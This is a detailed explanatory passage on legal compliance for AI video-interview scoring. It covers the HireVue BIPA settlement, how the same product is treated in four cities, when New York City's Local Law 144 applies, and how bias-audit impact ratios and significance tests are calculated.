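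HireVue removed visual analysis from new assessments in 2020, before the FTC took any public action, and announced the change in January 2021. It also published the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue promoted the audit as support for its claims of fairness, but ORCAA had examined only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and had not evaluated the facial analysis that prompted EPIC's complaint.

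Some older models may have remained in use after the announcement. HireVue states that it began phasing out the models at issue in the later litigation in 2020 and had retired them entirely by February 2023. A candidate could therefore have been assessed by an older model up to three years after the phase-out began. Employers should ask any vendor that has "discontinued" a feature when the version they use changed.

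Kristen Deyerler sued HireVue in an Illinois state court in January 2022. She alleged that it had scanned applicants' facial geometry without the disclosures and consent that BIPA requires, according to Shaak's *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants’ Facial Scans*. The case, *Deyerler v. HireVue*, moved to federal court that March. On February 26, 2024, the court let most of the claims proceed but narrowed the one that accused HireVue of unlawfully profiting from the data, according to Law360's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that HireVue had collected biometric data.

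HireVue lost another motion to dismiss in November 2025. On January 20, 2026, both sides agreed to end the federal case, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports. The dispute continued in state court, and on June 25, 2026, a court in Lake County, Illinois, gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement.

The settlement covers people who, while in Illinois, completed an interview that involved one of the disputed models. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) gives the class period as January 27, 2017, to June 25, 2026. The end date is the day the settlement received preliminary approval and does not mean HireVue was analysing faces in 2026. HireVue denies that it collected biometric data covered by BIPA or broke the law, and the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing.

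Each valid claim receives an equal share of what remains after costs, which Open Class Actions put at about $150. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund, and the three class representatives for $6,000 each. If the court grants both in full, the remainder is

$3,750,000 − $1,250,000 − 3 × $6,000 = $2,482,000

Before administrative and legal expenses, that would pay about 16,500 people $150 each, or 15 percent of the $1,000 that BIPA sets for a negligent violation. In exchange, they would avoid the risk of losing at trial.

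Claims closed on October 13, 2026, and the court scheduled the final approval hearing for October 28. Payment depends on final approval. Claimants can look for the court's decision and a payment date on the official settlement website, Video Interview BIPA Settlement.

### One product in four cities

Suppose a company wants to use the same interview product to hire customer service staff for offices in Chicago, Baltimore, Boston and Berlin, and one candidate applies in each city. The product compares each candidate's face with an identity document, scores enthusiasm from facial movements, and scores honesty and problem solving from the transcript. The table covers only the laws described above.

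| City | Face match | Enthusiasm from the face | Honesty from the words | Problem solving from the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | BIPA release | Notice, explanation and consent; BIPA release advisable | Notice, explanation and consent | Notice, explanation and consent |
| Baltimore | Signed waiver | Signed waiver advisable | No special consent | No special consent |
| Boston | No special consent | No special consent, unless used to judge honesty | Probably prohibited | No special consent |
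| Berlin | Outside the emotion ban | Prohibited | Outside the emotion ban | Outside the emotion ban |

The company has to turn off the enthusiasm score for the Berlin candidate, because consent doesn't make it lawful. The face match doesn't infer emotion, but EU data protection law separately restricts biometric identification. In Boston, the company has to remove the honesty score. It also has to put the lie-detector notice on its application form, even if it never uses such a test.

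The Baltimore candidate must sign the waiver before the face match. If she refuses, a recruiter could check her identity document by eye on a video call. The Chicago candidate needs the most paperwork. Before she records anything, the company must explain the scoring and get her consent to it, along with a written release for the face scan. Either the company or the vendor must also be able to find and delete every copy of her interview if she asks.

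The company could instead drop the face match, the enthusiasm score and the honesty score everywhere. It would then avoid the EU ban, would not need the Maryland waiver, and most likely would not need a BIPA release. It would still have to give applicants notice and an explanation and get their consent in Chicago, and include the notice on its application form in Boston. This is the better choice for most employers because facial data added little to accuracy in the studies by Booth, Zhang and their colleagues.

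Remote jobs are harder to assess because the laws use different locations to decide who is covered. The Illinois video interview act applies to jobs based in Illinois, while the HireVue settlement covers candidates who were in Illinois during the interview. Someone in Chicago who records an interview for a job in Texas may have a BIPA claim even though the video interview act does not cover her. A company that recruits remotely should ask candidates where they will record the interview as well as where they would work.

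## Deciding whether New York City's bias-audit law applies

Under Local Law 144, whether an employer needs a bias audit depends more on how the recruiter uses an AI interview score than on the technology, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same product does not. The law doesn't ban these scores or require consent to them.

### What counts as an automated employment decision tool

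The definition is in section 20-870 of the New York City Administrative Code (2021). Software is an AEDT only if all of these are true:

- It is a computational process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
- It issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- The employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".
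- The decision is an employment decision, which means screening candidates for a job, or employees for promotion, within the city.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software meets the first condition only if it generates a prediction or classification and a computer identifies, "at least in part," the inputs and their relative importance. The regression models behind many interview scores clearly qualify, because training sets their weights. A formula that an employer writes by hand, such as two points for each year of experience, does not. A language model that grades answers against an employer's rubric is less clear. The employer chose the criteria, but the model learned in training which words count as evidence of teamwork, so it probably meets the "at least in part" requirement.

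The code excludes spreadsheets, calculators and databases only as examples of tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people. The exclusion therefore probably doesn't cover a spreadsheet that an employer uses to calculate a machine-learning score.

Simplified output includes scores, tags and rankings. HireVue's tiers are classifications, so they count as simplified output even if recruiters see no numbers. The rule excludes software that transcribes an interview, but not other software that calculates a score from the transcript, so products that ignore the face and voice can still be AEDTs.

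Employment decisions include screening as well as final decisions. The rule defines screening as determining whether someone should advance, which is usually the purpose of a recorded interview. But the person must have applied for a specific position. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law does not cover software that scans a résumé bank or helps an employer invite applications. An employer could probably score general interviews for a talent pool without an audit, until it uses those scores to screen applicants for a particular job.

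### Three ways to "substantially assist or replace" a decision

Most disputes are likely to concern the third condition. Under the rule, an employer meets it by using the output in any of three ways:

1. It relies solely on the output and considers no other factors.
2. It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

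The tier system HireVue has described falls under the first if a recruiter advances everyone in the top tier and rejects everyone in the low tier without looking at anything else, even though a person clicks the button.

For the second, an employer has to compare the output's weight with the weight of each of the other criteria, one at a time. The table shows four ways to weight an overall rating, in percent.

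| Video score | Résumé | Work sample | Does the video score outweigh every other criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 33 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | No, it ties with the résumé |
| 45 | 55 | 0 | No |

Oddly, a score that counts for 34 percent of the rating triggers the law, while one that counts for 45 percent does not. An employer might also split the software's score in two. If "communication" and "problem solving" count for 30 percent each and the résumé for 40, the software supplies 60 percent of the rating, but neither of its scores outweighs the résumé. DCWP could reply that both scores are a single output from one tool, but the rule does not address this.

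Nor does it define weight. Suppose the video score counts for 40 percent and a recruiter's résumé rating for 60, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The video scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20, while the recruiter gives nearly everyone a similar rating, with a standard deviation of 5. A candidate who is one standard deviation above average on each then gains:

- from the video score: 0.40 × 20 = 8 points
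- from the résumé: 0.60 × 5 = 3 points

The video score affects the final ranking more than the résumé score does, even though the formula gives the résumé more weight. An employer that relies on its formula to show that the law doesn't apply should check how much the scores for each component vary, as well as the percentage weights.

The third way is for a score to overrule a person's judgment. This happens when a recruiter likes a candidate's résumé but must reject her because her video score is too low. It can also happen when a reviewer watches the recording before seeing the score, which is otherwise a sensible practice. If the reviewer wants to advance the candidate but company policy lets the score prevail, the employer needs an audit.

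### How the rule became narrower than the law

The City Council passed the law in November 2021 without defining "substantially assist". DCWP published drafts of its rule on September 23 and December 23, 2022, held a public hearing on each, and adopted the final version in April 2023. It postponed enforcement twice, from January 1, 2023, to April 15 and then to July 5.

The law firm Proskauer observed at the time that the first draft already narrowed some of the law's broad wording. But according to Littler (2022), another law firm, that draft also covered using an output to "modify" a conclusion based on other factors. The second draft, DCWP's *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*, dropped "modify" and kept only "overrule." The agency said it changed the definition to make it more focused.

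Suppose a recruiter gives a candidate 8 out of 10, then lowers the rating to 7 after seeing a weak video score. That would have been enough under the first draft of the rule, because the score modified her conclusion. Under the final rule, this route applies only if the score overturns her conclusion, for example by turning an invitation into a rejection.

The final rule covers more kinds of software than the December draft, which included only models whose developers had refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Under that draft, a vendor could have argued that its tool was exempt because it had not been properly tested. DCWP dropped the refinement requirement but kept what Proskauer calls the "narrow definition" of substantial assistance.

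The second draft alone drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra. Employers' representatives and vendors such as SHRM and Workday took part, as did the New York Civil Liberties Union and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich. Some of the arguments appear in full on the city's rulemaking page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*:

- Mike Fetzer, who supported the law, wanted DCWP to adopt Congress's definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning and to strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics". Those terms are in the law itself, however, and an agency cannot delete them by rule.
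- NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked for an exemption for health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, about 29 for each, and objected to waiting ten business days after notifying candidates. The final rule contains no such exemption.
- Another commenter warned that the city might discourage tools that were fairer than the alternative, in which a recruiter scans a résumé for ten seconds and records no reason for rejecting it.

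The last argument has some merit, since the law doesn't require an audit of the recruiter. But it concerns whether to audit software at all, and doesn't justify requiring an employer to get an audit at a weight of 34 percent but not at 45 percent.

The case for a wider rule starts with the word "assist", since a score that supplies 45 percent of a rating substantially assists the decision in any ordinary sense, even if something else supplies the other 55. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law's purpose as making employers account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. A narrow definition serves that purpose poorly, because candidates can lose jobs over a score that ranks second among an employer's criteria.

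Defenders of the rule can point out that the law uses the word "substantially", so DCWP had to draw a line. A line based on relative weight is at least easy to apply when an employer uses a fixed formula, though many don't. The agency was also poorly equipped to design a better test. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She said it had tried to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants.

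DCWP does not appear to have amended the rule in June 2026, although some websites report that it did. In August 2026 the agency's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2021 law and the rule and mentioned no amendment. The websites may have confused the AEDT rule with final rules that DCWP issued on June 23, 2026, which Epstein Becker Green reports concerned sick and safe leave. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert of November 17, discusses proposed city rules on junk fees and AI chatbots but no change to the AEDT rule. The New York City Council has also kept the original definition. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of the tools used on city employees, refers back to section 20-870.

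### Why "a human decides" can be enough

An employer can often avoid the law by telling recruiters that the score is only one factor and that they make the decision. If recruiters do work this way, and the score neither outweighs every other factor nor is used to overrule anyone, the software is not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) under the rule. The employer then needs no bias audit, even if the software scores every applicant.

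Employers make this judgment themselves, which is a problem because neither the law nor the rule requires them to record how much weight recruiters give a score, or to tell DCWP that they consider themselves exempt. The rule therefore gives employers a reason to be vague, since an investigator can check a written formula but will find very little evidence if recruiters use their own discretion.

The law may apply even if an employer says that humans make the decisions, because the rule depends on how the employer uses the software's output. Suppose access logs show that a recruiter rejected all 600 candidates in the lowest tier after opening only 12 of the recordings and none of the résumés. In that case, she relied solely on the score for the other 588. Such logs are better evidence of reliance than a high rate of agreement between recruiter and software, because a recruiter who watches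 every interview carefully may reach the same conclusions as the software.

An employer in a borderline case would do well to get the audit anyway. A court could read "substantially assist" more broadly than DCWP's rule does, because the rule interprets the law but cannot change it. Recruiters may also rely on a score more when they are busy, treating it as a hint in a quiet month but looking at nothing else when 2,000 applications arrive.

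### Jobs in the city, remote jobs and candidates who live there

Guides to the law disagree about whom it covers, partly because the text refers to location in more than one way. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies the audit requirement "in the city", to screening for employment or promotion "within the city". Read alone, this wording could refer to where the recruiter works or where the job is. The notice requirement protects only a candidate "who resides in the city".

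DCWP resolved most of this in its answers of June 29, 2023. For an employer, the law applies if the job is based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with an office there. The candidate's home address affects only the notice requirement.

| Job | Candidate lives in the city | Candidate lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| City office, full or part time | Audit and notice | Audit only |
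| Fully remote, associated with a city office | Audit and notice | Audit only |
| Fully remote, associated with an office elsewhere | Neither | Neither |
| Office outside the city | Neither | Neither |

An employment agency in the city has to comply wherever the job is, and one elsewhere has to comply if the job meets either test for employers.

plainstamp's *NYC Local Law 144*, an online compliance guide, instead extends the law to city residents who apply for jobs anywhere, and attributes this view to DCWP. That contradicts the agency's published answers. A Brooklyn resident who applies for an office job in New Jersey gets no protection from Local Law 144 if the New Jersey employer does its own screening. A New Jersey resident who applies for an office job in Brooklyn benefits from the audit but has no right to the notice.

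DCWP refers to an "office", which leaves it unclear whether jobs in shops, hospitals and warehouses are covered. The law itself is not limited to offices, so a retailer hiring for a store in Queens should assume that it applies. DCWP also does not explain what associates a remote job with an office. The manager's location, the office named in the contract and the office whose budget pays the salary could all be relevant, and they may be in different cities.

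### Four cases

**A video score used as a cut-off.** A bank in Manhattan rejects everyone who scores below 36 out of 100 on a recorded interview and has recruiters review the rest. The law applies because the bank relies solely on the score to reject those candidates, even though recruiters carefully review everyone else. Adding a résumé check would not change this, because a candidate with a good résumé and a score of 35 would still be rejected because of her score.

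Suppose a museum in the Bronx shows its recruiter a video score next to each résumé and lets her decide how much weight to give it. If she reads the résumés and treats the score as a minor point, the law does not apply. But if she sorts the list by score and works down from the top until she has enough people, those at the bottom lose out because of their scores alone, and the museum needs an audit. The museum should check how she uses the scores before deciding that it is exempt.

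**A transcript summary without a score.** An insurer in Brooklyn uses a language model to condense each 20-minute interview into half a page. The rule's exclusion for transcription does not clearly cover summaries, but a neutral account of what the candidate said is neither a prediction nor a classification, so the law probably does not apply. This would change if the summary described her as a "strong communicator" or recommended a second interview, and the recruiter relied mainly on that. Either phrase is simplified output, even with no number attached. The insurer should therefore read a sample of summaries and not rely on the vendor's assurance that the product does not score anyone. (A summary that leaves out a candidate's best example can hurt her as much as a low score, but Local Law 144 does not address that.)

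Suppose a software company with offices in Manhattan and Austin, Texas, uses a video score as a cut-off for a fully remote support job. If the job is associated with the Manhattan office, the company needs an audit even if every applicant lives in Ohio, and it must notify any applicant who lives in New York City. If the job is associated with the Austin office, Local Law 144 does not apply, even to an applicant who lives in Queens. If the company has not decided which office the job is associated with, it should do so before advertising the job, based on where the team and its manager work. It would be hard to defend naming Austin if the whole team reports to Manhattan.

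## Calculating a New York City bias audit

An employer whose interview software counts as an AEDT needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The New York City Council defined a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests, at a minimum, for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity. The calculation takes only a few divisions, but deciding which data to use and what to count as success is harder.

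### Choosing an independent auditor

DCWP's rule requires an auditor who can exercise objective and impartial judgment. It disqualifies anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit

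The first condition has no time limit, so an engineer who left the vendor five years ago can't audit a tool she helped build. The other two apply only during the audit, so someone who was the vendor's bookkeeper until last month could apparently qualify.

DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. It allows a vendor to commission an audit that its customers rely on, although each employer is still responsible for making sure an audit took place. The auditor's fee can therefore come from a company that wants a good result.

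Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that this encourages "opinion shopping", in which companies look for a lenient auditor. They all worked for the audit firm BABL AI, and they observe that a firm risks losing business if its standards are stricter than the rule requires. Since the law sets no pass mark, a lenient auditor would help a client mainly by accepting a choice of data or outcome that makes the client look better.

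### Choosing historical or test data

Historical data come from real use of the tool on candidates or employees. Anything else is test data. An employer's options depend on how much it has used the tool:

| Employer's situation | Its own data alone | Data pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it but has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Allowed |
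| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Not allowed |

Pooling can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to other companies in the pool, and half of each group advance. One more employer adds 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 25 advance. Its own impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is

(5,025 / 10,100) / (5,050 / 10,100) = 0.995

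The employer may rely on the pooled figure. DCWP doesn't require the companies in a pool to be hiring for similar jobs, so an audit based mostly on warehouse applicants could cover a bank's interviews for analysts. The bank should also ask the auditor to calculate the bank's own ratios.

The rule also sets no time period or region for historical data. DCWP asks only that the audit include an explanation of any limits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York, based on the population figures in them. They work for the audit firm Eticas.ai and want the law to require data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits more relevant, but it would also shrink groups that are already small.

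DCWP has set no standards for test data. When an auditor uses test data instead of historical data, the published summary must explain why and describe how the test data was produced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that different ways of building a test set could lead to very different results. For example, recordings of actors reading scripts fluently in a quiet studio would reveal little about how video interview software handles an unfamiliar accent or a poor microphone.

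### Assigning candidates to groups

The audit uses the categories in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. These are two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups: Hispanic or Latino and, among everyone else, white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor must also combine sex with race or ethnicity, which adds 14 intersectional groups for a total of 23.

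An auditor may not guess a candidate's sex or race from a name or face, or use software to infer it. The auditor excludes candidates whose sex or race is unknown from the calculations that need that information, and reports how many were excluded. As Cen and Alur note, an employer that never collected this information could have thousands of interview scores and still need test data.

### Calculating ratios for a tool that selects

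If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group.

The Rules of the City of New York, in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, include a worked example with data from several employers. These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
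| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 0.480 | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.470 | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 0.517 | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 0.436 | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 0.522 | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 0.412 | 0.79 |

The auditor makes three separate comparisons. Men are the benchmark for sex, white applicants for race or ethnicity, and white men for the two combined.

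Auditors should also check that subgroup counts add up to the group totals, because the city's example contains an error. It lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 advanced, but the rows for Hispanic men and women add up to only 395 applicants and 172 selections. People of unknown sex could explain the 13 extra applicants but not the 32 extra selections. With the smaller figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of the published 0.97.

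If the tool sorts candidates into tiers, the auditor repeats the calculation for each tier. The results for a low tier are easy to misread. Suppose the software puts 40 percent of women and 20 percent of men in the tier that recruiters usually reject. Women have the higher rate, so they get a ratio of 1.00 and men get 0.50, even though women are at a disadvantage.

### Calculating ratios for a tool that scores

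If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median of the whole sample and calculates:

scoring rate = number in the group who score above the median / number in the group

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate

Take a video interview that 200 candidates complete, 120 from group A and 80 from group B. Above the median are 62 people from A and 38 from B:

- A's scoring rate = 62 / 120 = 0.517
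- B's scoring rate = 38 / 80 = 0.475
- B's impact ratio = 0.475 / 0.517 = 0.92

Scores tied at the median can affect the ratio, especially when a tool rates answers from 1 to 5. Suppose the median is 3. In one group, 20 percent of people score above 3 and 60 percent score exactly 3. In another, the figures are 10 and 70 percent. Counting only people above the median, as the rule requires, gives a ratio of 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. Including those at the median gives 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.00. The auditor should report how many people tied at the median.

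### Groups below 2 percent of the data

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still include the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving it out.

A percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to analyse. In a sample of 100,000, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a reliable ratio. But the city's example of a scoring tool has only 168 applicants, and four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4 percent of the data, so the auditor must include them.

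Those four men can affect everyone else's result. Three of them scored above the median, and their 75 percent rate tied for the highest. White men's rate was 35 percent, so their impact ratio was 0.47. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100 percent and white men's ratio would have fallen to 0.35, with no change in their own scores.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2 percent rule. They argue that it "systematically excludes" several groups, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who may be among the most vulnerable to bias. This overstates the rule's effect a little, because the exclusion is optional and the published summary must still include the group's rate. Abolishing the rule would also not solve the problem of small samples. In the census figures they cite, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander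 women make up 0.02 percent of New Yorkers. If 10,000 applicants matched the city's population, about two would be in this group, too few for a meaningful ratio. Pooling several years of data might help.

### What the required ratio leaves out

Lam and colleagues note that an employer can comply with Local Law 144 without its tool passing the audit. The employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.26 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

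The audit also doesn't test validity, so the auditor never has to ask whether high scorers do the job better.

A scoring audit can even miss a large difference in who advances. Suppose the employer in the example above invites only the top 20 candidates to the next round, 17 from A and 3 from B:

- A's selection rate = 17 / 120 = 0.142
- B's selection rate = 3 / 80 = 0.0375
- B's impact ratio = 0.0375 / 0.142 = 0.26

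The required figure is still 0.92. It counts the candidates in first and 90th place equally because both are above the median, but only the first-place candidate advances. Group B has nearly its share of the top 100 but far less than its share of the top 20.

If the software itself marked the top 20 to advance, it would be selecting candidates, and the auditor would have to calculate the ratio of 0.26. The rule is less clear when the software only supplies scores and the employer applies a cut-off. Arguably, the employer is still using the tool to select people, but a vendor's audit of raw scores would probably report only the median-based figure. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Because the required calculations are only a minimum, a careful auditor can report both ratios.

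### Better measures for scores

DCWP's first draft used averages instead of the median, dividing a group's average score by the highest group's average. That ratio depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 20 and 30 points, the ratio is 0.67. Adding 50 points to everyone's score raises it to 70 / 80, or 0.88, without changing anyone's rank.

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise both the mean and the median because neither captures the whole spread of scores. In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14, so the mean and median ratios are both 1. But at a cut-off of 64, about 16 percent of the more varied group would pass and only 1 percent of the other, for a ratio of 0.06. At a cut-off of 36, the less varied group would pass more often.

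Filippi and colleagues, from the London company Holistic AI, also tested real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as the cut-off. The data covered 77,460 people whose sex and ethnicity were known. The researchers checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons, and looked for ratios below 0.8.

The median and the actual cut-off led to different conclusions in four of the 20 comparisons. In three, the ratio was below 0.8 using the cut-off but not using the median. One of these was nearly a tie, at 0.79 using the cut-off and 0.80 using the median. The other two concerned people of two or more races, whose ratios were 0.85 and 0.88 using the median but 0.75 and 0.78 using the cut-off. In the fourth comparison, the ratio for Asian candidates was just below 0.8 using the median and 0.91 using the cut-off. The mean-based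 ratio stayed above 0.8 for every group in all four. On this evidence, the median is often adequate for a cut-off near the middle of the scores. It is a worse guide to the top 20 of 200 because that cut-off is much stricter.

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of candidates. Then:

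AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

AucDI is the average impact ratio across cut-offs. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false, so PfDI is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The weight π(p) reflects how likely the employer is to use each cut-off. If that likelihood is unknown, every cut-off gets the same weight.

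These averages can hide a problem too. One of the two groups whose ratio fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off had a ratio of 0.75 there, but its AucDI was 0.83. Its PfDI was 0.65, meaning that about a third of possible cut-offs would have produced a ratio below 0.8. Filippi and colleagues agree that an auditor who knows the cut-off should calculate the ratio there instead. Their measures are more useful to a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs. Such a vendor could also publish a graph of R(p) so that each customer can find the ratio at its own cut-off.

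### Small samples and statistical significance

With only three people from group B in the top 20, an auditor should check whether chance could explain the gap. A common test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and r is the rate for everyone together, which is 20 / 200 = 0.10. So

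z = (0.1417 − 0.0375) / √[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/120 + 1/80)] = 2.41

If the two groups had the same underlying chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.6 percent of the time, so the result is statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small numbers, gives almost the same result. The gap at the median has a z of 0.58 and is not significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 56 percent of the time.

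If the employer had advanced only six people, five from A and one from B, the impact ratio would have been 0.30, nearly as low. But according to Fisher's test, chance would produce a gap at least that unusual about 40 percent of the time.

The city's example of a tool that selects candidates shows why an auditor needs both the impact ratio and a significance test. Black applicants' ratio of 0.84 is above the four-fifths line, yet the gap between Black and white applicants has a z of 2.62, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Native American women's ratio of 0.79 is below the line, but it is based on only 17 people. If one more of them had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

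Testing many groups creates false alarms. If the tool treated everyone alike and the tests were independent, comparing 13 intersectional groups with the group that has the highest rate would produce at least one false alarm about half the time at the 5 percent significance level. An auditor should decide in advance how to correct for this, and should be more concerned about a gap that reappears the following year.

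The rule permits test data when an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but DCWP has not defined the phrase. Cen and Alur explain that the phrase doesn't make sense if taken literally. A significance test can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't prove there is no difference. If an audit counted as significant only when it found bias, the data from a perfectly fair tool would probably never be sufficient.

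A more sensible reading is that the sample should be large enough to detect a gap that matters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group. For rates of 10 and 8 percent, which also give a ratio of 0.8, the auditor needs about 3,200 in each group. An employer that advances a small share of candidates therefore needs much more data than one that advances half of them.

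Cen and Alur also ask who should bear the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, the employer has a reason to supply as little data as possible. The opposite presumption would require the employer to show that any bias is below some limit. In the example, the median-based ratio of 0.92 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 1.23, which is too wide to show either that the tool is biased or that the true ratio is at least 0.8. Readers could see this if the auditor published the interval.

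### What a fuller audit adds

An auditor can complete the required calculations with a spreadsheet of scores and demographic data that the client supplies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call this reliance on clients' data a common problem. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random and run the software alongside the developer and the auditor. Submitting false data would then be riskier, but the city would need staff who could run the software.

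Cen and Alur, computer scientists at Stanford and MIT, argue that every auditor should at least have "black-box access", the ability to submit inputs and see the resulting scores. This doesn't reveal the vendor's code or training data, but those would be less useful on their own, because the same training data can produce models that behave very differently. With black-box access to an interview tool, an auditor could score an answer before and after correcting its transcript, or have people with different accents read the same words. An auditor with only historical scores couldn't separate such effects from differences in what candidates said. Black-box access doesn't show why the developers made their choices or how to fix a problem.

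An auditor should also follow candidates beyond the score. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino use "effective bias" for the bias in the final outcome, after people have interviewed candidates and made offers. A tool can rank two groups equally while managers hire mostly from one of them, or human reviewers may correct some of the software's errors. To trace these effects, an auditor needs records of each stage. In its 2023 slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*, DCWP advises employers to record how they used each tool and how else they evaluated candidates.

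Lam and colleagues add two parts to the calculations that the law requires. The first covers governance. Someone at the audited company must be responsible for the risk of bias, have defined duties and show that they have carried them out. The second is a risk assessment of how people use the tool. For example, if recruiters contact mostly the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check who appears on that page. In the interview example, the auditor would likewise check who is in the top 20. Their audit also tests selection rates for statistical significance and requires the company to justify which outcome it counts as success, such as getting an interview or getting hired.

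In Lam and colleagues' approach, the company does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence, for instance by watching someone repeat a calculation. This keeps auditors from reviewing their own work, but Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping. None of their main criteria requires evidence that scores predict job performance, so an employer that wants the auditor to check this has to add it to the contract.

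## Judging a published bias audit

Local Law 144 requires employers to post a summary of each bias audit online, so anyone can check the figures. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find and concluded that the audits are inadequate tests for bias. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has brought complaints about hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others can check the work.

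### How the researchers found and coded the audits

The city keeps no public list of audits, so from July 2023 the researchers searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, where one audit often led them to several more. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies.

By early November 2024, the researchers had 44 reports from 31 organisations. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit, which gave 116 audits. They put every group's figures into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. Where a published selection rate didn't match the counts beside it, they kept the published rate and noted the mismatch.

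The sample leaves out employers that published nothing, and those employers may have had worse results. The sample is also two years old. The ACLU runs a public tracker of newer audits, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits* listed the tracker as active in March 2026.

### How to read a ratio below 0.8

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

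This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate, because an audit can contain up to 23 ratios and small groups often produce low ones by chance. In an earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio in an audit has a 4 percent chance of being low, and the ratios are independent, the chance of at least one low ratio among 18 is

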